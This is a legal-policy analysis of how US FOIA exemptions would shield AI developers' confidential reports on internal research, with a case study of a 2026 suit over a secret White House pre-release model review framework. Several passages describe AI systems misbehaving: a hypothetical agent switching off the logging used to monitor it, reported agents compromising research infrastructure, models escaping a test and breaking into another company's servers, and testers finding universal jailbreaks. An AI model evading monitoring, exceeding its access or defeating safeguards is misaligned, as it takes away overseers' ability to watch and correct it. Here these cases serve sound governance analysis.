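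The plants had no legal claim that could have blocked the intrusion, and CISA warned them only about five months later that their filings might have been exposed. An AI developer's equivalent filing might describe an unreleased model's capabilities or the weaknesses in its safeguards. The developer can reduce the danger only in advance, by negotiating how the agency will store the report and leaving out technical details the agency does not need.

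## How would Exemption 4 apply to a report on an AI developer's internal research?

Exemption 4 would probably give strong protection to information about a developer's technical methods and spending. An agency would find it harder to withhold information about the developer's safety incidents and its doubts about its own safeguards. How much of a report is protected therefore depends on what the agency asks for. Since 2025, researchers have been proposing lists of what such reports should contain.

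### What such a report might contain

Most AI rules apply when a company releases a model. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), these rules require minimal disclosure about what a company develops and uses internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early study of how to govern internal use, also acknowledges a "significant information gap" about such use.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, urge policymakers to consider requiring standardised reports to governments and outside auditors. The co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and staff of Anthropic and Microsoft. They suggest that companies report:

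- how they divide research spending among staff, computing for experiments, and computing for AI systems that do research
- what fraction of research contributions AI systems produce, and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient
- how they decide to use a model more widely inside the company, how they oversee it, and what incidents it has caused.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) had already described 14 possible metrics and rated the sensitivity of each. It gave the highest rating to the distribution of computing power across research activities and to the use of AI in high-stakes decisions. It rated researcher headcount and attempts by AI systems to subvert research as moderately to highly sensitive, and the share of spending that goes to computing as moderately sensitive. It recommended that governments build confidential reporting systems, possibly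 using industry-wide aggregates. However, aggregates would hide little if very few companies reported. If only two did, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes questions about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. The questions include how long AI systems work without human steering, what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tested if a model can fool its monitors. A developer would report every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use changed significantly. It would publish a high-level summary and send the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties.

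The proposals overlap a good deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also recommends tracking the share of research engineering tasks that AI agents complete, but it does not settle which indicators companies should report at a minimum.

These researchers consider an item sensitive if it could help a competitor, expose a weakness or damage a reputation. Exemption 4 is narrower because it protects only trade secrets and commercial or financial information. A regulator could therefore accept an item through a confidential channel, intending to keep it secret, and still lose a FOIA case over it.

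### A hypothetical quarterly report

Suppose a developer has to report to a federal agency every quarter, the interval California already uses for summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments. The agency has promised in writing to keep the report private, the developer has published none of it, no separate statute protects it, and the government has not classified it. A newspaper then requests a copy.

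| Item in the report | Likely protection | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A training method | Strong | It is part of how the company makes its product, and a rival could copy it. |
| Computing budget and staffing | Strong for the budget, arguable for bare headcounts | Spending is financial information, but courts disagree about employee numbers. |
| Share of research tasks completed by AI agents | Arguable | It says something about productivity but gives a rival little to copy. |
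| An incident in which an agent weakened its monitoring | Arguable | The technical details are easier to protect than the fact that it happened. |
| A frank assessment that safeguards may be inadequate | Arguable, but close to weak | The company must connect an embarrassing opinion to its trade and to lost business. |
| Results of the agency's own tests | Weak | The agency produced the results itself. |

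The agency's promise and the company's secrecy should be enough to make the first five items confidential. Disputes would mostly be about whether each item is commercial or financial, and whether releasing it would foreseeably harm the company's business. The agency might argue that the Trade Secrets Act means it doesn't have to prove harm, but after recent rulings it has little reason to rely on that argument.

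### The training method

A training method is a procedure for turning data and computing power into a model. It fits the D.C. Circuit's definition of a trade secret well because the company uses it to make a product it sells.

A method tried only on an unreleased model could still be a trade secret, even if a requester objects that its commercial value is unproven. The Department of Justice cites a 2007 Oregon ruling that a manufacturing process can be a trade secret if it "may" have commercial value. In 2017 an Illinois court also accepted the raw materials used in manufacturing and testing processes as trade secrets. A developer could compare those materials to the data it uses to train and test its models.

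The description has to be specific, though. Courts have refused to protect a product's general category of ingredients when it did not reveal the formula. For the same reason, they would probably not protect a statement that a company uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. They would be much more likely to protect the particular rewards, data and sequence of training steps.

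Trade secret status would be especially useful in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California. That court's narrow definition of "commercial" might exclude a research method that the company did not write up for sale, but a trade secret does not have to meet that definition.

Secrecy and harm should be easy to prove. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose and found them least open about training data, training computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. This makes a developer's sworn claim of secrecy more believable, though an industry survey cannot prove what one company does. Disclosure could harm the developer by letting a rival use its method without paying for the experiments that produced it.

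### The budget and the staff

A computing budget is financial information, and disclosing it would also help competitors. Chan, Padarath and their co-authors note that data on computing use reveal a company's resources and research productivity, and that many frontier developers stopped disclosing the computing power used for their main training runs in 2024. Charnock and colleagues add that details of how a company allocates its computing power could alert competitors to a new training run well before the model's release.

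They also worry that news of a large shift towards internal use could push competitors to automate their own research faster. That may be a good policy reason to keep the figures private. But under the Second Circuit's *Seife* ruling, the agency would have to rely on injury to the developer's business, and a faster race mainly harms everyone else.

Staff numbers are less likely to be protected, given the Ninth Circuit's ruling on contractors' headcounts, although a Texas court took a broader view in 2002 and protected information about workers' employment and wages. Outsiders can also estimate a developer's headcount from LinkedIn, which makes secrecy and harm harder to prove. The company would have a stronger claim to protection for a table showing how many researchers and how much computing power each project receives, because that reveals its priorities.

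### The share of research done by AI agents

The developer might report that AI agents complete 60% of a certain kind of research task without help. A court in Washington, D.C., might well accept this figure as commercial because it describes how productively the company develops its products. But the Ninth Circuit might find the figure as remote from trade as the security company's headcount.

The harm is also uncertain. A competitor would learn that this level of automation is possible and how its own agents compare, but not how to achieve it. *Seife* accepted even a small commercial benefit to rivals as harm, so the agency could still win if someone at the company explained how a rival might use the number, for instance in deciding how much to spend on its own agents.

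A company that publishes similar figures, as OpenAI has, would have a weaker claim. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the median researcher used more than $600 worth of coding agents a day in mid-August, at the prices customers pay. For the tenth of researchers who used agents most, the figure was more than $7,000. The research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

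A second publication followed on 18 November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". By then some researchers were using up to $23,000 of AI a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated rates at which agents completed tasks without human intervention:

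| Tasks that would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

If OpenAI sent these numbers to an agency, it could not claim that they were confidential. An unpublished number of the same kind, such as the next quarter's update of the 46% figure, is a harder case. A requester would argue that OpenAI does not "customarily" keep its completion rates private, since it published two sets of research-automation figures in under three months. In September the company also wrote that it would continue to be transparent about its progress and that the law should require developers to track such progress publicly.

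OpenAI could reasonably argue that its general statements about transparency don't defeat its claim to confidentiality. According to Baker Botts, the D.C. Circuit held in *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. FAA* (2023) that broad promises of "transparency" do not destroy an expectation of confidentiality. OpenAI also said in September that it would balance transparency against the need to protect "security and proprietary information". What OpenAI has published weakens its claim more than its promises do, because it shows which kinds of information the company is willing to release.

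The outcome would probably depend on how narrowly a court defined the information. OpenAI could argue that it publishes company-wide averages but never success rates for a particular unreleased model or research team. The court in the Tennessee Valley Authority case drew a similar distinction when it protected the insurer's pricing, even though the insurer had published sample policies. A court would probably be less sympathetic if the public and private figures differed only in date.

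Other developers have published figures too. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic estimated that AI did 1% of its research and development work almost unaided in March 2026, and 26% by August. One company's figures can still be confidential after another publishes its own, because the test depends on how the owner treats the information. But as more companies publish, each will find it harder to explain how one more percentage would help a rival.

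### The incident

Suppose an AI agent is told to speed up an experiment and switches off some of the logging that staff use to monitor the agent. Staff notice the next day and restore the logging. The developer's report describes what the agent did, how the monitoring works, and how staff discovered the problem.

The company would compare this account to the reports of lens complications and nuclear plant problems that the D.C. Circuit treated as commercial. A requester would compare it to the medical emergencies on aircraft that a trial court called "chance events". The company's comparison seems better, because an agent's behaviour depends partly on how the developer trained and supervised it. The comparison would be stronger if the developer sold the same model to customers, because the incident would then be evidence of how a product performs.

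The company should not argue that information about the incident is commercial merely because publicity would hurt it. In 2015 a trial court in Washington, D.C. used similar reasoning to protect the names of companies in a government security program, because disclosing them "could have a commercial or financial impact". The D.C. Circuit's 2023 ruling on execution drugs makes that argument much less reliable.

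Harm would be easier to show for some sentences than for others. Chan, Padarath and their co-authors warn that news of subversion attempts could undermine confidence in a company's products and reveal specific vulnerabilities. A description of which logs the agent disabled, and why nobody noticed until the next day, might help someone attack the developer's systems, and the company could estimate what a break-in would cost it. A sentence stating only that an incident occurred would hardly help an attacker, so to withhold it the agency would need evidence that releasing it would drive customers away. The agency would most likely release part of the report, confirming the incident but removing the technical explanation.

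The developer's disclosure habits would again affect its claim. OpenAI disclosed in September that on 20 July it had shut down a system used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. A company that has made such an announcement can still argue that it keeps the technical details and most minor incidents private, but it would have more trouble arguing that it never tells the public when its agents misbehave.

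### The frank assessment

The assessment is the hardest of the company's own items to classify. Suppose the safety team writes that its monitoring would probably miss a capable model that was trying to hide its actions, and that the company may be relying too heavily on that monitoring.

This could be protected even though it is an opinion. In 2007 a Washington court held that a telecommunications consultant's professional opinions were "clearly" commercial. The closest precedent may be *Majuc v. DOJ* (2022), another Washington ruling, which treated assessments of a bank's compliance policies as commercial, along with its protocols and an analysis of its transactions. However, the New York ruling on Volkswagen's compliance program had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. A general warning about AI safeguards looks more like the Volkswagen material, because it has no obvious link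 to sales or marketing. An assessment of the safeguards on a model that the company plans to sell to hospitals, for example, would have a clearer link to trade.

Proving harm could be awkward for the company. Embarrassment is not enough, so an executive might have to swear that customers would cancel contracts if they knew what the company's safety staff thought. That statement would normally go into the public court file, where those customers could read it. The company could describe the expected losses in general terms, but judges have often rejected vague declarations.

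General doubts about AI safety are also no longer secret. In September OpenAI publicly admitted that it does not yet know how to safely reach full self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of their own successors. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki published an essay at the same time describing growing dangers and calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Developers therefore cannot easily claim that every expression of concern is confidential. But a finding that a particular safeguard failed a particular test could still be confidential, because the public statements do not reveal it.

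Secrecy could affect candour more in the safety team's warning than anywhere else in the report. Charnock and colleagues cite a warning from the evaluation group METR that pressure to publish might discourage developers from examining their own practices closely, in case they find something unfavourable. They suggest that confidential reviews can make companies less averse to scrutiny. But under *Seife*, a loss of candour does not count as harm by itself. The safety team's warning therefore has less protection than the computing budget, even though staff have more reason to soften the warning if they expect the public to read it.

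### The agency's own tests

Suppose the agency tests the unreleased model for dangerous cyber capabilities and sends the results to the developer, which attaches them to its quarterly report with a response. The results would not become information obtained from the developer just because the developer sent them back, and the agency would still have its own copy.

The 1969 ruling on the government's hearing-aid tests suggests that Exemption 4 would not cover the results of an agency's own tests. The developer would rely on the 2004 ruling about raisin inspections and argue that the tests merely recorded the characteristics of a confidential product. A court could accept that argument, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of "obtained", particularly if agency staff designed the tests and interpreted the results.

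Test results may include system descriptions, internal documents or model settings that the company supplied. The agency could withhold those parts, and any comments that would reveal them, as the Federal Aviation Administration did with Boeing's submissions. A bare score on a test the agency designed would be harder to withhold.

According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI gave US and UK government testers access to unreleased versions of classifiers, systems that detect prohibited uses. The testers found ways around them, including universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Publishing a working jailbreak could clearly harm a developer, but harm alone does not bring a record under Exemption 4. The agency might have to rely on another exemption, such as the one for classified information if the results had national security implications.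 The government makes that choice, and the developer cannot make it by marking the document.

### What drafting could change

The developer could strengthen most of its claims by drafting the report carefully. It should mark individual passages and explain each marking, because if the whole report is marked confidential, the agency can't tell a training method from a number already on the developer's website. Before filing, it should also compare each item with what it has already published. If it wants to protect an unpublished completion rate, it needs to explain how that rate differs from those it has released.

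The best time for the company to prepare sworn statements is when it files the report, because a judge may refuse to consider new evidence offered after the agency has decided to release the report. A research manager could describe who is allowed to see the training method and what a competitor would gain from it. Someone in sales would be a better witness on whether the company might lose customers over an incident.

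An express written assurance of confidentiality would help protect every item that comes from the company. It should cover the report and its later updates, and set out what happens if the agency shares them. The example includes such an assurance. Without one, a requester could argue that Exemption 4 requires it, a question on which courts disagree. That argument would be stronger if the agency's form only warned that FOIA might apply.

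Separating facts from judgements also makes sense. If the report describes an incident in one paragraph, the monitoring system in another and the safety team's opinion in a third, the agency can release the first without exposing the rest. But an opinion that stands alone may no longer look commercial, so the company should still state which product, contract or research cost each judgement concerns. Adding irrelevant sales figures would achieve little, because the agency could remove them and release the opinion.

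Drafting cannot make the agency's test results the company's own, restore the secrecy of published figures, or guarantee that the agency will choose to withhold an exempt passage. A company could reduce its exposure by replacing the frank assessment with a sentence saying that it reviews its safeguards regularly, but the regulator would then lose the warning it needed. The company would have a reason to do this even if the report were kept completely secret from the public because, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, a private report can limit public embarrassment but cannot stop the regulator from finding the company's practices inadequate.

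## How has Exemption 4 been used for AI developers' submissions in 2026?

In October 2026 the federal government cited Exemption 4 to withhold the names of organisations it had cleared to use AI developers' unreleased models. It argued in *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, a FOIA suit about a White House program for reviewing models before release, that the names came from confidential customer lists that developers had submitted. The suit does not concern internal research reports, and customer names are easier to call commercial than most of what such reports would contain.

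### An unpublished framework

President Trump set up the program on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

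- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The executive order does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. It says the government's access should be subject to "appropriate" confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, which could help a developer prove that it received an assurance of privacy. But the order cannot support a claim under Exemption 3 because it is not a statute, and it states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. A developer would be safer with a signed agreement.

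The framework could eventually produce records similar to internal research reports. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that participating companies may face probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Protect Democracy did not ask for the companies' answers to such questions.

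The government had already shown it could act without a developer's consent. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a directive on 12 June that led Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within 90 minutes. The Bureau relied on an export-control power that nobody had used on an AI model before. Undisclosed trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 first, and the Bureau lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to limit its newest models to government-vetted partners.

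The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August and chose not to publish it. Three days later it went through the document at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). According to press reports collected in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), the framework covers only closed models. During the 30-day review, the model reportedly stays in a high-security environment that logs access, and even the developer's employees face restrictions on using it.

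An unnamed White House official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone.

### The request and the refusal

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government in the United States, sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the Treasury. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's text, its legal basis, and the names of companies that had joined it, been invited to join, or been considered. It also asked for similar records about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and AI companies coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities.

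Protect Democracy wanted the agencies to expedite the requests. ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The group sued all four agencies on 1 September and sought an injunction to get the records by the end of the month. Two of the defendants are White House offices, and FOIA covers only some such offices, but one of the two, ONCD, had proposed its own FOIA regulations in March.

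Protect Democracy narrowed its request in a joint status report on 15 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the organization now sought the framework's text, the terms GOLD EAGLE offered to AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programs. It no longer sought a list of participating developers.

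On 30 October ONCD answered for all four agencies. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and refused to release any part of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement that the two sides had reached in September. Bot Mutiny describes the Vaughn index that accompanied ONCD's letter:

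| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework's text, dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The Exemption 3 claims rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The index listed the draft order as the record of both programs' legal authority and listed no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

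The government did not claim that the framework's text was confidential commercial information, and its claims for the text under other exemptions have weaknesses. Exemption 1 requires proper classification, so the government will have to reconcile that claim with the official's remark in August. Exemption 5 covers documents within or between agencies, but the White House had already gone through the framework with selected companies.

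For the 28 messages, the government argued that the trusted partners "are derived from" confidential customer lists that ONCD had received for national security purposes. The first message predates the framework by five weeks and comes from the period when only trusted partners could use Mythos 5, so some of the messages may concern those earlier restrictions rather than the framework. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of the claims by 6 November.

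### A precedent from another security program

A 2015 ruling offers the government some support. In 2011 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked the Department of Homeland Security for records of a pilot program to protect defence contractors' networks. Under the program, the government gave classified information about cyber threats to companies that volunteered, or to their service providers. EPIC wanted to know whether the program complied with wiretap laws.

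The Department withheld the participants' names under Exemption 4, and Kessler (2015) upheld that decision in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. United States Department of Homeland Security*. EPIC had objected that many of the names appeared in emails between government employees. Kessler replied that the names had still come from the companies, which had identified themselves in order to join.

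Kessler also found the companies' names confidential. The government had agreed in signed agreements with the companies to protect their identities. It said in a declaration that publicity could attract hackers and that customers might see participation as an admission of weak security. EPIC argued that the participants were already known, because only defence contractors could join. She answered that a company's other dealings with the government did not reveal whether it had joined this program.

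Kessler treated the names as commercial because disclosing them could hurt the companies' business. The D.C. Circuit's 2023 ruling on execution drugs has since weakened that argument.

### Would the customer-list claim succeed?

The government can avoid that problem if the names are in fact customers' names. A customer list shows who buys from whom, and that information is commercial whether or not publishing it would hurt anyone. The Sixth Circuit reasoned similarly in 2026 when it treated the membership lists in the Tennessee Valley Authority case as a law firm's client lists.

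It is less clear that every trusted partner came from a developer's list, because the executive order has officials and developers choose the partners together. If a developer submits the names of 200 customers and officials approve 40 of them, those 40 names still reveal part of what the developer submitted, even though officials made the selection and wrote the email. But if officials add a hospital that has never dealt with the developer, Kessler's reasoning about the government emails would not cover the hospital's name, because it did not come from the developer and does not reveal a customer.

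The government should therefore have to show where the names in each of the 28 messages came from. Kessler required something similar under Exemption 7(D), which protects confidential sources in law enforcement. The Department of Justice's *Elec. Privacy Info. Ctr. v. DHS* (2015) explains that she rejected the government's 7(D) claim because, although it had promised the participating companies confidentiality, it had not shown that every one of them had given it information.

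Proving confidentiality should be easier, but the executive order is of limited help. It attaches confidentiality terms to the government's access to models, but not to the choice of trusted partners. The government would do better to produce a separate promise of confidentiality for the customer lists, in case the court decides that Exemption 4 requires one. It would also need evidence that the developers keep these lists private. The claim would not cover any partner whose early access is already public.

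After *Argus Leader*, it makes little difference whether developers submitted the lists voluntarily, so Protect Democracy's doubts that the framework is really voluntary are unlikely to affect the Exemption 4 claim.

The government must also show foreseeable harm, which Kessler did not consider because EPIC's request predated the 2016 amendment. The index's reason, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, explains where the names came from but not what would happen if they became public. A developer could probably supply the missing evidence, for example by explaining that rivals would learn whom to approach from a list of organisations eager for its newest model. Under the Second Circuit's approach, a cyberattack on one of those organisations would count as harm only if the developer also lost business as a result.

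Even if the names are exempt, Exemption 4 would not justify withholding all 46 pages. In the EPIC case, the Department released 1,386 pages in whole or in part and withheld 362 entirely. ONCD could similarly delete the customers' names and release whatever its officials wrote about the conditions of access. It might also release the partners' names without saying which developer each one deals with. That would be riskier, because there are few frontier developers and a reader might work out which one is involved by matching the dates of the messages to known model releases.

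The Exemption 4 claim will probably succeed for names that the government can trace to a developer's list and fail for much of the surrounding text. But the judge may never rule on it, because the government also claims Exemptions 1 and 3 for all 28 messages, and either could be enough to withhold them.

The refusal is only modestly reassuring for developers considering what to tell the government. Twelve weeks after the request, the agencies had released nothing and had claimed Exemption 4 even for emails that officials wrote themselves. But the administration also wanted to keep its own framework secret, so its interests matched the developers'. An agency that wanted to publish might read the exemption much more narrowly.

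### The dispute over secrecy

The administration's defenders have cited national security and said the framework is still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). The case for protecting the partners' names is stronger than for protecting the rules, because a list of the organisations using an unreleased model with advanced hacking abilities would greatly help anyone who wanted to steal the model.

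Secrecy may also encourage companies to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary system will have gaps if major developers decline to join. The government argued in the EPIC case that companies would need assurances of confidentiality before they joined similar programs. Kessler gave this argument some weight, although her opinion cites no company that had stayed away for fear of publicity. In 2026, developers have a reason to cooperate besides confidentiality, since they have seen how quickly the government could get Anthropic's models suspended.

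Critics have mostly objected to the secrecy of the rules. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reported. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), warned that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government.

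Smaller developers have a more practical complaint. Fortune reports that much of the industry does not know which models the framework includes, what its thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. A small company might therefore not know whether its next model will need review, while its largest competitors have discussed the rules with the officials who wrote them. In August, senators asked for an unclassified explanation of the administration's limits on access to models. Their letter, *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), also argued for a public framework set by statute, so that companies and their customers could "understand the rules of the road".

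Outside safety researchers cannot see the rules either. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy notes in its complaint that OpenAI and independent evaluators published detailed accounts of the incident within about six weeks. But the evaluators could not tell whether the government's review would test for the same failure.

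The government could answer most of these objections by publishing the rules and the criteria for choosing partners, without naming any customers. It would be harder to answer the complaint's argument that the public cannot tell whether some companies or countries received early access through undue influence. Checking for undue influence would require the customers' names, and Exemption 4 does not let a judge release them merely because the public has a strong interest in knowing.

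## Which other arrangements protect reports more strongly?

A statute that specifically forbids disclosure usually protects a report better than Exemption 4, if it covers the report. Congress has passed many such statutes, including several on cybersecurity, but none specifically for AI developers' internal research. California has exempted some reports from AI developers from its public records law. A company can also keep a document outside FOIA by never giving it to a federal agency, as may happen with the safety audits that six AI companies have promised the White House.

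### How an Exemption 3 statute works

To qualify under Exemption 3, a federal statute must leave officials no discretion about withholding, set particular criteria for withholding, or refer to particular types of matters to be withheld. In court, the agency has to show only that the statute meets this standard and covers the record. The agency does not have to prove that the information is commercial or that the company keeps it private, unless the statute imposes those conditions. It also does not have to show foreseeable harm.

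The difference would matter most for a safety team's frank warning about its own monitoring, which is hard to protect under Exemption 4. If a statute barred the release of any risk assessment that a developer submitted under it, the agency could withhold the warning just by showing that it was part of such an assessment.

Congress has tightened the Exemption 3 standard twice. In *FAA v. Robertson* (1975), requesters wanted the Federal Aviation Administration's reports on how well airlines operated and maintained their aircraft. The airlines' trade association objected to disclosure because the inspection program, it said, depended on confidentiality. The agency relied on a law that gave its head broad discretion to keep such information secret, and the Supreme Court held that the law was sufficient. Congress rejected that result the next year and wrote most of the present standard. Since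 October 2009, any new statute must also cite Exemption 3 expressly, so a new law that told an agency to keep AI developers' reports confidential without citing the exemption would not qualify.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists dozens of laws that courts have accepted as grounds for withholding records. The protected records include tax returns, census answers, patent applications, cockpit recordings and hospitals' reviews of their own care. The laws on hospital reviews come closest to what a developer's safety team might want, because they cover an institution's examination of its own failures.

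A qualifying statute protects only the records it covers. In 2021 the Second Circuit ordered the government to release a consultant's report on how the Indian Health Service had handled a doctor who abused patients, because the report did not count as a medical quality-assurance record. The food-stamp statute in *Argus Leader* is also on the Department's list, but it did not cover the sales figures in that case.

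Some of the listed statutes borrow Exemption 4's wording. Under the tobacco-control law, for example, information that companies report to regulators is covered only if it is exempt under Exemption 4. Such a statute can require an agency to withhold what it might otherwise choose to release, and it avoids the dispute over harm, but it does not widen the category of protected information. The Trade Secrets Act does not offer these advantages, because the D.C. Circuit held in *CNA* that it is not an Exemption 3 statute.

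### Five federal laws compared

The following laws are the most relevant to AI developers. They differ in what information they protect and in what else the government or a court may do with it.

| Law | What it covers | Does it bar public release? | Does it limit use in lawsuits or regulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 | Nonpublic information on the security of critical infrastructure that someone volunteers to the Department of Homeland Security with a written claim to protection | Yes, including under state records laws | Yes. Nobody may use a good-faith submission directly in a civil suit without the submitter's written consent. Officials may use it only for infrastructure security and criminal cases. |
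| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Technical signs of cyber threats, and defensive measures, that companies share with the government | Yes, including under state records laws | Partly. Governments may not use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, but it may inform cybersecurity rules. Companies that share properly also get protection from liability for sharing. |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 | Reports of serious cyber incidents and ransom payments | Yes, including under state records laws | Yes. Courts and regulators may not admit the report as evidence. Governments generally may not regulate a company using information that came solely from its report. |
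| Defense Production Act, section 705(d) | Information obtained under section 705 that the submitter asks to keep confidential or the President deems confidential | Yes, unless the President finds that withholding it is contrary to the interest of national defence | No |
| Cooperative research rule, 15 U.S.C. 3710a(c)(7) | A research partner's trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and some joint results | Yes for the partner's information. The agency may protect joint results for up to five years. | No, although the agreement itself may add limits |

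The 2002, 2015 and 2022 laws are all in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, and the Department of Justice's list contains no statute from that title. The list leaves out statutes that no court has considered as well as those that courts have rejected, so the three laws' absence does not mean that courts would reject them. The 2015 and 2022 laws both cite Exemption 3, as any law passed after 2009 must, and a court would probably accept them.

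None of the three would cover a whole internal research report. The 2002 law could cover a developer's warning that an unreleased model can break into power-grid software, but it is unlikely to cover the developer's research budget or the share of research that AI agents complete. It also applies only to information that a company volunteers, so it would not cover any quarterly reports that the Department legally compelled.

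The 2022 law is useful mainly as a model. Once the necessary regulations take effect, it will require companies in critical sectors to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. It also extends the same protection to voluntary reports. If an AI agent broke into a company's research servers, that might qualify as an incident, but a general doubt about safeguards would not.

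The 2022 law also reduces the risk that a candid report will help someone sue the company that wrote it. Neither the report nor any draft created solely to prepare it is subject to discovery, though plaintiffs can still demand the underlying logs, emails and test results.

Congress faced a similar problem with the census. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission obtain a company's own copies of its census reports, although the law barred the Census Bureau from revealing the originals. Congress responded by protecting the copies too. In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the Court held that the census law blocked discovery as well as FOIA requests. A statute for AI reports would also have to protect the developer's copy, or a plaintiff could request it from the developer.

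### Is the 2015 act still in force?

The 2015 act is in force in early December 2026, but only until 11 December unless Congress extends it again. Its long-term authority expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it in short-term funding bills (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). One extension was due to end on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap bill moved the date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). The act's protections were still in place in November (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

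Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, has blocked a long-term renewal. He wants an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has sponsored two bills that would extend the law through fiscal 2035. Business groups are instead asking Congress to put a ten-year renewal into the annual defence bill, as Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*.

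If the act lapsed, it would still protect information that the government obtained while it was in force, but it would not protect new submissions. Protect Democracy quotes a senior administration official who said that without renewal the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities would be "fundamentally challenged".

The act's coverage is a harder problem for AI developers than its expiry date. It covers details such as software flaws and methods of defeating security controls. A developer could argue that a technique its model used to disable monitoring qualifies, but the company's opinion of its own safety program clearly does not. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what is needed for AI. But he wants Congress to add terms for newer threats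 such as distillation attacks, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a copy of it.

### The Defense Production Act and the 2023 order

Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act has the widest coverage of the five laws. It applies whether or not information is commercial or concerns cybersecurity, so it could protect every part of an internal research report that the government obtained under section 705, including the safety team's opinions. An official who wilfully violates it commits a crime.

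President Biden relied on this law in the Executive Office of the President's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order of October 2023. The order required companies developing the most powerful models to report on their training plans, their protection of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), and the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to collect such reports every quarter. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, before the Bureau had completed the rule.

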